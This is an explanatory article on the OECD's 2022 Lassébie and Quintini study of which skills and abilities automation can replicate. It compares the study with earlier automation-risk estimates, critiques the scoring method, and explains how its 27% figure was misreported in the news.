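# Lassébie and Quintini (2022): the OECD's assessment of which skills and abilities automation can replicate

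## How automation risk was estimated before the paper, 2013 to 2021

*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* is a working paper by Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, published it in December 2022 in the series of its Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs. Lassébie and Quintini asked AI experts how far technology could replicate about 100 human skills and abilities, then worked out which occupations rely most on the replicable ones. Researchers had by then been estimating automation risk for almost a decade, and the best-known estimates ranged from 9% to 47% of jobs.

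### What O*NET records

Most of these estimates use the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor created in 1998 and updates regularly. It covers almost 1,000 occupations, and most of its information comes from surveys of people who do the jobs and of occupational experts, according to Green's 2023 chapter *Artificial intelligence and jobs* in the OECD's *Employment Outlook*.

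O*NET describes an occupation in several ways, including by its tasks and by the skills and abilities that workers bring to it. A task is a concrete piece of work that belongs to one occupation, as when lawyers select jurors or brickmasons cut bricks to size. *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019) puts the number of tasks at roughly 20,000. A skill is a developed capacity, such as negotiation, while an ability is a more enduring trait, such as finger dexterity or memorisation. Because the same skill is used in many occupations, a list of about 100 skills and abilities can describe work across the whole labour market, whereas a list of tasks runs to thousands.

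O*NET gives each skill and ability two ratings for each occupation. Importance measures how much it matters in the job, and level measures how much proficiency the job demands. For manual dexterity, O*NET's example of a low level is screwing in a light bulb, of a medium level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible, and of a high level, performing open-heart surgery. Manual dexterity may be as important to an orange packer's job as to a surgeon's, but the packer's level would be far easier for a machine to match.

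Researchers often apply these American ratings to other countries. Green defends the practice with a 2012 OECD study by Michael Handel, who compared O*NET scores with similar measures from European, Canadian and British surveys. The correlations averaged 0.80, which means occupations rank in much the same order from place to place. But there is evidence that the same job can involve different work in different countries. Quintini (2019), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the OECD asks workers what they do in their jobs. She found that differences in tasks within the same industry accounted for about 70% of the gap in automatability between Canada and other countries, and differences in the mix of industries for 30%. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) replaces the single score per occupation with country-specific measures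 of AI exposure for 108 countries. American ratings are probably safer for ranking occupations than for comparing how much risk two countries face.

### Exposure and automation

This literature discusses both AI exposure, which is the overlap between what AI can do and what a job requires, and automation, in which technology takes over work a person used to do. Green points out that an exposure score doesn't show whether AI will displace workers or help them, and that AI is only one of several automation technologies, which also include robots. A job can therefore score high on exposure and low on automation risk.

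Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, put the difference into a formula. Suppose an occupation produces reports from a technology input *A* and a human input *H*:

*Y* = [α*A*^ρ + (1 − α)*H*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the number of reports, α is the weight of technology in the work, and ρ determines how easily technology can replace people. With equal weights and ten units of each input, the occupation produces ten reports. If the technology becomes twice as effective and the human input stays the same, output rises to 13.33 reports when the two are strong complements (ρ = −1) and to 14.83 when they are close substitutes (ρ = 0.8). The gain is larger for substitutes because it depends less on the people. Exposure is the same in both cases. The example holds human hours fixed, so it cannot show how many workers a firm would keep, which also depends on how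 many more reports customers would buy once the price fell.

### From 70 labels to 47% of employment

The figure that set off the modern debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Carl Frey and Michael Osborne drew on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department and worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought the computer-controlled equipment of the day, given enough data, could perform all its tasks. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

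Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to estimate the risk for the remaining occupations. They had identified three kinds of work that machines still did badly, which they called engineering bottlenecks, and used nine O*NET variables as proxies for them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation; originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represented social intelligence. They used O*NET's level ratings where these existed, because a level corresponds to something specific a machine would have to do.

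The model, a Gaussian process classifier, learned from the 70 labels how the nine variables related to automatability. It gave every occupation a score *f* and converted this to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). Unlike a simple linear model, it could capture cases where one variable mattered only when another was high. Frey and Osborne tested it 100 times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the other half. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, it scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for the linear version.

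That is a good score for reproducing the researchers' own labels. It shows that their judgements followed a pattern in the O*NET data, but nobody could yet check whether those judgements were right. Frey and Osborne accepted this, treating each label as a noisy estimate of whether the occupation could be computerised, which would be known only once somebody had done it.

Frey and Osborne then extended the probabilities to 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, those between 0.3 and 0.7 for 19%, and those below 0.3 for 33%. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, office support and production, and, more surprisingly, a large share of sales and service workers. These were jobs that technology could take over within "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast how employment would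 change or consider whether automating a job would be profitable.

### Counting jobs instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, argued that this overstates the risk because people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had put the automation potential of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at 98%, but only 24% of those clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the automation potential was 92% and the share who worked without either was 4%.

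Arntz and her colleagues estimated automation risk for individual workers rather than whole occupations, using American responses to the PIAAC survey. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker had several possible Frey and Osborne probabilities. The researchers gave these equal weights and fitted a regression that predicted the probability mainly from the tasks workers reported, but also from characteristics such as education, income and firm size. They then gave more weight to the probabilities closest to the regression's predictions, ran the regression again, and repeated this until the weights settled. Finally, they used the fitted regression to estimate risk for workers in other countries.

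With the same 70% threshold, an estimated 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, also used individual PIAAC responses but stayed closer to Frey and Osborne's method. As Quintini describes it, they used the Canadian sample because it recorded occupations in much finer detail. That let them identify the occupations Frey and Osborne had labelled, find survey questions resembling the original bottlenecks, and predict the risk for jobs in other countries. They estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk, with a probability of automation above 70%. A further 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, as Josten and Lordan (2022) report in *Automation and the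 changing nature of work*.

The three headline figures do not cover the same countries, which makes the later two look further apart than they are. Hyee reports in a later OECD publication that Nedelkoska and Quintini's approach gave 10% for the United States alone. The American estimates are therefore 47%, 9% and 10%, and the large drop comes with the move from estimating risk for occupations to estimating it for individual jobs.

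Some of that drop reflects how people actually work, since many people in occupations rated high-risk spend part of their time on tasks that machines did poorly. Some of it probably comes from the statistics. Regression predictions tend to bunch closer to the average than the values behind them, and Arntz and colleagues did find far fewer jobs at either extreme than the occupation-based method produced. A fixed cut-off at 70% magnifies such a shift, because a job whose estimated risk falls from 75% to 65% is no longer counted as high-risk, though its risk is still substantial. Nedelkoska and Quintini found that 14% of jobs had a risk above 70%, but 46% had a risk above 50%.

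Neither later study collected new expert judgments about technology. Arntz and her colleagues treated the 2013 probabilities as the outcome to explain, and Nedelkoska and Quintini built on the expert assessment behind those probabilities. Both sets of results therefore depend on a small group's view of 70 occupations, formed at a time when, as Frey and Osborne noted, no chat program had convinced the judges of an annual Turing test competition that it was human. Better data on workers could correct for variation between jobs but could not update the group's view of what machines could do.

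### Fresh judgements about tasks and abilities

Osborne consulted experts again, working with Paul Duckworth and Logan Graham to survey 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and AI. Each specialist saw five occupations, with the five most important tasks of each, and rated how fully existing technology could automate each task, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). This produced 4,599 ratings across 70 occupations. The researchers combined the ratings using a method that gives more weight to raters who tend to agree with others, then used O*NET's skill, knowledge and ability ratings to estimate scores for 2,067 types of work activity.

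Among the large occupation groups, production work had the highest average automatability score, at 3.40, followed by office and administrative support at 3.30. College teaching in the humanities was among the least automatable activities, at 1.06. These scores are on a four-point scale, so they are not comparable with the estimates of 47% and 9%.

The weak point in Duckworth and colleagues' study was the step from tasks to skills. Their best model's predictions were within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average every time, so O*NET skills and abilities, at least as the model used them, improved the predictions only slightly. It is also suspicious that programming and technology design were among the features that most lowered an activity's automatability. Duckworth and colleagues noted that either their respondents' own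 work was relatively safe from automation or the respondents had misjudged it.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans worked from abilities instead and measured each occupation's exposure to AI. As Green describes it, they took progress scores for nine AI applications, such as image recognition, from a project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation. For each application, they asked 200 gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether it could be used for a given ability, such as near vision. For each ability, they multiplied each application's progress score by the share of workers who answered yes, then added up the nine results. They averaged these totals over the abilities an occupation needs to get its exposure.

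By this measure, AI advanced most in information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed between 2010 and 2015, and least in abilities related to strength. Managers, business professionals and engineers therefore rank near the top for exposure, and cleaners and farm labourers near the bottom. This nearly reverses the usual ranking for automation risk, since Quintini found that this risk falls steadily as wages rise. The two rankings don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The exposure scores also have limits, because they rely on gig workers, who are not AI experts, and on progress data that stop in 2015.

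### What happened to the high-risk jobs

By 2021, enough time had passed to compare risk estimates with actual employment. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez used the OECD's task-based risk measure and tracked employment in 38 occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country, and it grew faster in the countries that had faced higher risk in 2012, according to the OECD's policy brief on the study.

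Within countries, jobs at high risk of automation grew more slowly than jobs at low risk, by 6% compared with 18%. Marrison, summarising the study, lists skilled agricultural workers, clerical support workers and metal and machinery workers among those whose prospects had worsened, while Broecke cites growth of 51.3% for information and communication technology professionals. Workers with little education became more concentrated in high-risk occupations, but their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because there were fewer of them.

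This modestly supports the risk rankings. Occupations that researchers had marked as vulnerable grew more slowly, but trade or changing demand could produce the same pattern, and growing more slowly is very different from disappearing. The test also covers only the years to 2019, and its measure is still based on the 2013 assessment.

There were also signs that the broad bottleneck groups were too coarse. Frey and Osborne had counted finger dexterity as a barrier to automation. Josten and Lordan, who used patents and news coverage to classify occupations as newly automatable, found that finger dexterity was associated with automation, while arm-hand steadiness, which O*NET also classes as a fine manipulative ability, had a strong negative association with it. Sorting out such cases required rating skills and abilities individually. Duckworth and his colleagues had asked experts about tasks,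 and Felten and his colleagues had asked gig workers about abilities, but only about AI. None of these studies had current expert ratings, for both AI and robotics, of the full range of skills and abilities that jobs require.

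## The 2021 expert survey and how it scores occupations

In 2021, Lassébie and Quintini surveyed experts from several fields of AI research, who rated how far technology could replicate each of 98 skills and abilities. Experts from the same fields had helped develop the questionnaire, the OECD Expert Survey on Skills and Abilities Automatability. The respondents did not have to judge whether a machine could replace a bookkeeper or a lorry driver.

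The study also included interviews with experts, which help explain the ratings. Lassébie (2023) reports in *Skill needs and policies in the age of artificial intelligence* that, according to these experts, AI could in some cases compose and perform music and produce visual art. Developers had trouble going further because people disagree about what makes art good, which makes it hard to assemble reliable examples for training an algorithm.

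### One rating for AI and robotics

Each rating covers AI and other automation technologies, such as robotics, together. Green gives several reasons for this. Researchers can rarely tell the technologies apart in their data, and even when they can, firms tend to use several that reinforce one another, so it is hard to say which affected jobs. The experts also told Lassébie and Quintini that most recent progress was in AI, and that AI was improving older technologies. Earlier robots could move only objects of a fixed size along a programmed path, while newer ones use AI to pick up objects of different shapes at unpredictable angles.

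Rating software and machines together is sensible for a study of automation, because a warehouse picker faces much the same risk whether the breakthrough comes in the robot's gripper or in its vision software. But a combined rating makes it impossible to work out how much of an occupation's risk comes from better software and how much from better machines. The split affects how soon automation could happen, since a firm can usually install software faster than it can buy and fit robots.

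By contrast, Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that experts in another OECD exercise thought the limits of robot hardware often overshadowed what the AI could do, and that rating the two separately might be clearer.

### From ratings to a score

To score an occupation, Lassébie and Quintini averaged the experts' ratings for each skill or ability, then averaged across the skills and abilities the occupation uses, giving more weight to the important ones:

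*R* = (*I*₁*A*₁ + *I*₂*A*₂ + … + *I*ₙ*A*ₙ) / (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₙ)

Here *R* is the occupation's automation risk score, *A*₁ is the experts' average rating for the first skill, and *I*₁ is O*NET's rating of how important that skill is in the occupation. The score runs from 0 to 5 and is not a probability, so a score of 2.5 doesn't mean a job has a 50% chance of disappearing.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an occupation uses three skills. The experts' average ratings are 4, 2 and 1, and the importance ratings are 4, 3 and 5. The score is then

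(4 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 1) / (4 + 3 + 5) = 27/12 = 2.25.

A simple average of the three ratings would be 2.33. The weighted score is a little lower because the skill that technology replicates worst is also the most important.

If a second occupation uses three other skills and the experts rated each of them 2.25, its score is also 2.25, whatever the importance ratings. Yet technology can already do one part of the first job well and can barely do another, whereas it is mediocre at every part of the second, so an employer has no obvious part of that job to hand over to a machine.

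The score alone is therefore not enough, so *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* also looks at the share of an occupation's skills and abilities that are highly automatable and the share that are bottlenecks. If, for illustration, a rating of 4 or more counted as highly automatable and a rating of 1 or less as a bottleneck, one third of the first occupation's skills would fall into each group, while the second occupation would have none in either.

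An occupation's score is easily confused with the share of its skills that are highly automatable. Green's chapter defines the highest-risk occupations as the top quarter when ranked by score. BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023) instead describes them as jobs that use more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that experts consider easy to automate. The OECD's *AI and automation are shifting skills and deepening regional labour shortages* also measures risk by how many of an occupation's skills technology can automate. These rules can select different occupations. In the invented example, the two occupations have identical scores, but a rule that required more than 25% of skills to be highly automatable would include only the first.

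Averaging over many skills also makes the score less sensitive to any one rating. If an occupation used all 98 skills and abilities equally, a one-point change in the rating for one of them would shift its score by only about 0.01. This limits the effect of one odd rating, but a breakthrough in automating a single skill would also barely change the score, even if that skill was the main reason the job still needed people.

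### What the method gains

Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled whole occupations 1 or 0, so readers could not tell which part of the work had determined a label. With separate ratings for each skill, anyone who doubts an occupation's score can trace it to particular skills and dispute their ratings.

Separate ratings also make the assessment easier to update. If technology improved at the third skill in the invented example and the skill's rating rose from 1 to 3, the occupation's score would rise from 2.25 to 3.08. The new rating would also apply to every other occupation that uses the skill, without anyone having to relabel those occupations. This is useful because the survey dates from the year before ChatGPT came out. However, a new panel might use the scale more strictly or more generously than the old one, and mixing their ratings could then make a difference between raters look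 like a change in technology.

The method also divides the work sensibly between the experts and O*NET. AI researchers know what machines can do, but they may know little about what a metalworker does. O*NET's information about jobs comes largely from people who do them. The experts in Kalamova's study, by contrast, had to judge tasks from particular occupations. They sometimes searched the internet to find out what the work involved, and several said they found it hard to match jobs in metalworking or cosmetology to what robots can do.

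### What the average leaves out

An average lets skills that are easy to automate offset those that are hard to automate. Sometimes that is reasonable. If software can do half of an office worker's tasks, the employer may need fewer office workers even though nobody can automate the other half. But when work must be done as a whole, the skill that is hardest to automate can determine whether a machine can do the work. A robot that can select the right products and keep a salon clean still can't give a customer a perm if it can't handle hair.

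Kalamova makes a similar point about a measure that counts how many of the capabilities needed for a task AI has reached. AI may reach most of them and still be unable to do the task, and she calls the method simplistic. The experts in her study also warned that errors add up when a machine carries out several steps in a row. A hypothetical robot that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It could be rated highly on each separate skill and still be unusable.

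Part of Lassébie and Quintini's answer is to report shares beside the score, which still show the bottlenecks. They also interpret high scores cautiously. In the highest-risk jobs, they expect technology to take over some of the work, employers to reorganise the rest and workers to retrain, rather than the jobs to disappear altogether. This interpretation makes an average easier to defend, because it describes how much of a job technology could affect, though it is a poor guide to whether the whole job could disappear.

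The formula also doesn't account for the level of skill a job demands. Each skill has one expert rating, weighted by O*NET's rating of its importance to the job. If manual dexterity is equally important to an orange packer and a surgeon, it adds the same amount to the numerator of both scores. The surgeon's score will probably still be lower, because surgery also depends on other skills that technology replicates poorly. The ranking may then be right, but the score would still mislead anyone asking which parts of a surgeon's work a robot could take over.

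Even at a given level, a skill can be easy to automate in one setting and hard in another. Lassébie's account of robotics gives examples. Robots with manual dexterity have worked in factories for decades, but finger dexterity is more difficult. Robots can now pick up and place objects at a practical speed, but they struggle to push with the right force, feel textures or handle very small things. Engineers have also built robots that can inspect the cramped space inside an aircraft wing, but these would be of little use under a kitchen sink. A single rating for "finger dexterity" or "cramped work space" has to cover all these cases.

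Many of the machines that work in cramped spaces also need a person to operate them remotely. Similarly, according to Lassébie, AI tools often plan schedules better than people do, but a person still has to enter the time constraints and can accept or reject the result. Two experts could agree about what such a tool does and still disagree about how far it replicates the human skill.

Finally, the survey was about what technology can do, not whether firms will use it. Green points out that a firm will replace workers with a machine only if the machine is cheaper. Some experts in Kalamova's study thought that a specialised system might do a task well and still cost more than a person. Law and ethics matter too. Green doubts that firms will ever do without a human chief executive, no matter how many of the job's tasks AI could perform. Firms that adopt new technology also often take years to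 reorganise around it. A high score is therefore a poor guide to when, or whether, employment in an occupation will fall.

### How reliable are the experts?

Some evidence on this comes from AI and the Future of Skills, a separate OECD project. Révai describes it as the part of a wider OECD programme on AI and work that assesses what AI and robots can do. In 2022 the project asked computer scientists to rate tasks from the practical and written tests that people take to qualify for an occupation. It chose these tasks because they are more concrete than abilities like perceptual speed, so its starting point was almost the opposite of Lassébie and Quintini's.

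Twelve experts considered 13 tasks from six occupations in the first trial, in July 2022. For each task they said how confident they were that AI could do it, choosing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "don't know". They were to consider techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, and could allow for a reasonable amount of work to adapt a technique to the task. A week after completing the survey, they met online for three hours to discuss the results.

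The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same yes-or-no answer on nine tasks, with 0% and 25% counting as no and 75% and 100% as yes. Most thought AI could do four of these tasks but could not yet do the other five. Kalamova calls this a full consensus, although seven out of 12 is only a bare majority. The remaining four tasks had no majority either way.

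Some experts were also much more optimistic than others. Across all 13 tasks, one had an average confidence of 30% and another 73%, while the other ten were between 40% and 60%. Averaging the experts' answers removes much of the effect of these differences. If someone as sceptical as the first expert had replaced the most optimistic one, the average for the whole panel would have fallen by less than four percentage points. But averaging can't correct the error if the question biases every expert in the same direction.

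Some of the survey questions seem to have been unclear. One task asked for a three-dimensional computer model of a part without saying whether the part was a cup, a car or something else. The experts also had to guess whether to imagine a general-purpose system or one built for the task, and whether it would operate in a tidy factory or somewhere less predictable. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. On average, the experts were 35% confident that a machine could do a manicure, which the survey described briefly, but 19% confident that one could do chemical waving, a perm treatment it described in detail. Kalamova thinks the short description may have hidden some of the difficulties, but that manicures may also be easier for a machine.

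This is a worry for ratings of general skills, because "negotiation" is even vaguer than "manicure". One expert might think of haggling over a used car and another of negotiating a peace treaty.

The second trial, in September 2022, was closer to Lassébie and Quintini's approach. The project broke nine of the tasks down into general capabilities, such as mobility or understanding language, from a list of 18 by the consultancy McKinsey. For each capability, the experts rated what AI could do on a three-level scale and then judged what a person would need to do the task.

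Many of the experts found the survey confusing. The category for generating language used a web search result as an example, which has more to do with finding information than with writing. The scale referred to a "human level" without making clear what that was, and gave few concrete examples, such as picking up an egg, to show what a level meant. Some experts didn't know whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability in the specific task. They recommended clearer definitions and at least five levels for most capabilities.

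The results also depended on how the project asked the question. For each task, the project calculated the share of capabilities in which the experts thought AI was at least as good as the work required. For some tasks, this measure was similar to the result of the first trial, in which the experts had judged the task as a whole, but for others the two differed. Both trials collected opinions, so they can't show which measure was closer to the truth. But since the two differed for some tasks, one can't assume that adding up ratings of separate capabilities shows whether a machine could do the work.

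Lassébie and Quintini used a different questionnaire, and the AI experts who helped develop it may have caught some of these problems. Their ranking of occupations is also less sensitive to errors than the individual ratings. If every rating were half a point too high, every occupation's score would be too high by the same amount, and the order would stay the same. Errors that affect only some skills are more serious. For example, if the experts overestimated what robots can do with their hands, construction workers' scores would rise more than managers' scores, and the gap between them would look larger than it is.

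## What the paper found and what the 27% figure means

### Skills and abilities

The experts thought technology had got better at several things that researchers used to consider hard to automate. Lassébie lists fine arts, manual and finger dexterity, work in cramped spaces, expression and comprehension, scheduling, and advising. Fine arts, finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces were four of the nine bottleneck variables Frey and Osborne had identified eight years earlier.

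The cognitive skills on the list matter more for office work. In 2017, an OECD study found that computers did slightly worse than adults on even the easiest literacy questions in the PIAAC survey. Lassébie reports that by 2023, experts in another OECD study thought AI could answer about 80% of the survey's literacy questions. Her examples of advising are more modest, such as software that recommends products to shoppers, identifies machine parts that need replacing or chooses a student's next module. This is much narrower than the advice a solicitor gives a client, so the label "advising" overstates the progress.

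*AI and work* (Broecke, 2022), an article by an OECD economist that cited the study before its publication, lists the main bottlenecks as complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction. Lassébie also counts teamwork, multitasking and communication among the skills that were still harder to replicate. Written and spoken expression had become easier to automate, but communication involves more than writing a clear message. A manager, for example, also has to notice when a colleague has misunderstood it.

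### Occupations and workers

Construction and extraction workers, including miners, and workers in farming, fishing and forestry have some of the highest automation risk scores. Production and transportation workers come next. In the ranking as Green reproduces it, management is at the bottom along with community and social service, which includes social workers and counsellors.

Construction's position at the top is a little surprising. Duckworth and colleagues' experts had rated production and office work as the most automatable, and a building site is much less predictable than a factory. Green suggests in an endnote that one can think of bricklaying or farm work as many routine tasks that workers do in a non-routine order. If so, a score that averages separate skills probably captures the routine tasks better than the judgement needed to decide what to do next when it rains or materials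 are late. Construction may therefore rank higher than it should.

Low-skilled workers are especially likely to work in the highest-risk occupations. Lassébie explains that older automation technologies still threaten their jobs, that AI is improving many of those technologies, and that these jobs usually require only skills that technology can replicate.

She also recommends extra training for older workers, but for a different reason. They are less likely to have digital skills, and in 2015 their participation in adult learning was about 22 percentage points lower than that of people aged 25 to 53. This suggests they may find it harder to adapt to new technology, but it doesn't show that their jobs are at higher risk of automation.

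The pattern is different for AI alone. Lane (2024), in *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, expects disruption for white-collar workers with degrees. She thinks the main risk for women, older workers and people without degrees is missing out on jobs related to AI.

### Why high exposure can go with low risk

Managers are among the workers most exposed to AI and among those least at risk of automation. In the 2012 figures that Broecke reproduces, managers score 0.85 on an exposure scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for building workers and 0.33 for labourers in farming, forestry and fishing.

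Part of the explanation is that the exposure scores measure how much AI has *progressed* in the abilities a job uses, whereas the automation risk score measures how much technology can do in total, including robots and older machines. In an invented example, a manager's job uses four equally important skills: ordering information, scheduling, negotiating and leading a team. On the experts' scale of 0 to 5, AI raises the ratings for the first two from 2 to 4, while the other two stay at 1, so the manager's risk score rises from 1.5 to 2.5. A builder's job also uses four equally important skills, all rated 3, and AI raises one of them to 4. The builder's risk score rises only from 3 to 3.25 but remains well above the manager's.

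The bottlenecks keep the manager's score low, but that doesn't make the job safe, since technology in this example is now good at half of the manager's skills.

The employment evidence from before generative AI is mostly reassuring for highly skilled workers. Broecke cites OECD research which found that, among occupations that use computers heavily, those more exposed to AI had higher employment growth from 2012 to 2019. One exception comes from a study Green describes of equity analysts, who predict how shares will perform. Analysts were more likely to leave the profession if they covered companies with a lot of public data, which AI can analyse more easily.

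### How much of a high-risk job technology can do

Even in the highest-risk occupations, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable, according to *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. Lassébie also says that these jobs usually lack strong bottlenecks, so most of the skills they need are presumably ones where technology can do part of the work or needs a person's help.

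This is why Lassébie and Quintini expected reorganisation and retraining rather than the end of these jobs. In an example from Lassébie's chapter, an AI-powered robot at a Canadian manufacturer took over measuring and cutting glass for tiles. The workers who used to do this by hand now load the material and monitor the machine's output.

However, an occupation can survive and still lose many jobs. Suppose the highly automatable skills take up a quarter of everyone's working time and a machine takes them over entirely. If customers don't buy more of the product, the occupation then needs only three workers for every four it had. The 18% to 27% finding is good evidence that machines couldn't take over whole occupations, but it is weak evidence of how many people those occupations will employ.

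Some evidence suggests that firms do retrain people. The OECD surveyed employers in finance and manufacturing who had adopted AI. Among those who said it had changed the skills they needed, 64% in finance and 71% in manufacturing had retrained or upskilled their workers. Only 17% and 14% had responded with redundancies or by not replacing people who left. But the survey didn't cover construction or farming, where the risk scores are highest.

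The workers who most need retraining tend to get less of it. Across the European Union in 2021, low-skilled workers' participation in education and training was on average 8 percentage points lower than that of more educated workers.

### What the 27% counts

The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023* reported that the highest-risk occupations account for 27% of employment. Lassébie and Quintini had put the figure at 28%. Green attributes the difference to their wider set of countries, some outside the OECD. The *Outlook*'s more exact average is 26.8%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OECD Warns "27% of Jobs at Risk of Disappearing Due to AI"* (2023). The employment data are from 2019, two years before the experts gave their ratings.

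The 27% figure follows largely from the definition of "highest-risk" as the top quarter of the ranking. The OECD ranked fairly broad occupational groups, and if every group employed the same number of people, the top quarter would account for 25% of employment, whatever the experts thought of the technology. The figure is two percentage points higher only because the groups at the top employ slightly more people than average.

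The headline figure would still have been 27% if the experts had rated every skill one point lower, because a uniform change in the ratings doesn't change the ranking. For the same reason, the figure wouldn't change if technology improved enormously but equally across all skills.

This is why one can't compare the 27% with the earlier estimates of 47%, 9% and 14%. Those estimates count jobs with an estimated probability of automation above 70%, so in principle they could have come out anywhere from zero to 100%. The difference between the OECD's 14% estimate in 2018 and its 27% figure in 2023 therefore doesn't show that the risk nearly doubled.

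The 27% is also not a forecast of job losses, although The Asia Business Daily's headline presents it as one. Some of the OECD's own wording made this mistake easier. Its press release, *Job markets remain tight though inflation is hitting real wages* (2023), correctly refers to occupations at "highest risk". But the web page for its *Employment Outlook* (2023) calls them "high-risk", and in 2024 the OECD wrote that 27% of jobs "have a high risk of automation". An occupation can be among those at highest risk without its risk being high. In their launch presentation, *Employment Outlook 2023*, Cormann and Scarpetta (2023) showed the country results on a slide titled "But there are risks to employment", which also invites people to read them as a forecast.

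### Differences between countries

The figure is more useful for comparing countries. The OECD used the same list of highest-risk occupations for every country, so a country's share can be far above or below 25%. The Asia Business Daily gives the figures for the countries with the highest shares, and the OECD's 2024 publication reports shares below 20% for Luxembourg and the United Kingdom.

| Country | Share of employment in the highest-risk occupations |
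|---|---|
| Hungary | 36.4% |
| Slovak Republic | 35.7% |
| Czech Republic | 35.2% |
| Poland | 33.5% |
| Lithuania | 31% |
| OECD average | 26.8% |
| Luxembourg and the United Kingdom | Under 20% |

Sweden also has one of the three lowest shares. The lowest national share is 18%, about half of Hungary's, according to the OECD's *Changing skill needs in the labour market*. Green links the higher shares to manufacturing and routine work, which are more common in the countries at the top.

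These differences reflect only the mix of occupations in each country. A machine operator gets the same score in Hungary as in Sweden, although Quintini's comparison of Canada with other countries suggests that tasks within an industry can differ a lot.

Wages also affect how soon firms automate. Green notes that automation saves firms the most money when wages are high and unemployment is low, so a Hungarian factory may have less reason to buy a robot than a Swedish one, even though Hungary has more people in the highest-risk occupations. The country figures are a better guide to where many workers may need retraining if automation spreads than to where it will spread first.

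### The "25 of 100 skills" definition

When the *Outlook* came out on 11 July 2023, many news reports, including BusinessLIVE's, defined the highest-risk jobs as those using more than 25 of 100 easily automated skills. RTÉ's *27% of jobs at high risk from AI revolution* (2023) and the South China Morning Post gave the definition in identical sentences.

The wording probably spread through a Reuters story, which PYMNTS's *OECD: 27% of Jobs like Administrative Work Could Be Easily Automated* (2023) cites for the 27% figure. PYMNTS attributes the definition to the OECD's report, but Green's notes to the country chart use the top-quarter definition. Neither the launch slides nor the press release's passage on automation mentions a 25-skill rule. Reuters may have got it from an OECD briefing, or someone may have confused the top 25% of occupations with 25 out of 100 skills.

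The definition doesn't fit the study's results. An occupation that needed all 98 of the skills and abilities in the survey, with 18% of them highly automatable, would use only about 18 highly automatable ones. Even at 27%, an occupation would have to need nearly all 98 to use more than 25 highly automatable ones. A 25-skill rule would therefore exclude many, and perhaps all, of the occupations that the OECD placed in the highest-risk group.

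PYMNTS and The Asia Business Daily also wrote as if 100 skills were easy to automate, but 100 is roughly the total number the experts rated. PYMNTS's headline used administrative work as its example, although the groups Green lists as most at risk are in construction, farming, production and transportation.

The Decoder's *3 in 5 workers fear being replaced by AI* (2023) combined the 27% figure with the ranking for AI exposure. It said managers, chief executives and engineers were particularly at risk, and labourers and cleaners relatively safe. But the 27% comes from a different ranking, in which managers are near the bottom.

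## Measuring the same jobs after generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Lassébie and Quintini's experts rated the technology of late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. The OECD has since reused their ratings, compared them with estimates for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and built a new measure of AI exposure.

### A different rule for high risk

The automation estimates in the OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024), a chapter on regional labour markets, come directly from the 2021 ratings, but the OECD changed the rule for high risk. A skill or ability now counts as highly automatable if experts rated it above 3.5 out of 5 on average, and an occupation is at high risk if more than 25% of its skills and abilities are highly automatable. By this rule, 12% of workers are at high risk, compared with 27% in the highest-risk occupations under the earlier rule.

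The 12% figure is better for tracking change because, unlike the 27% figure, it would rise if technology improved equally across all skills. But it is also sensitive to small changes in ratings. In the highest-risk occupations, between 18% and 27% of skills are highly automatable, so some of these occupations must be close to the 25% threshold. If the average ratings of two or three common skills rose from 3.4 to 3.6, whole occupations could cross it.

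The rule may also explain the news reports' "25 of 100 skills" definition. The survey has about 100 skills, so someone could easily have turned "more than 25% of an occupation's skills" into "more than 25 skills".

Construction looks much safer under the new rule. In European data for 2022, over 33% of manufacturing jobs were at high risk. Mining and quarrying came second with a fifth of that share, so construction's share was at most about 7%, even though construction workers are near the top of the 2022 ranking. The construction industry probably has too few office workers to explain such a low figure. More likely, technology can replicate many of a builder's skills moderately well but few very well, which produces a high average with few ratings above 3.5.

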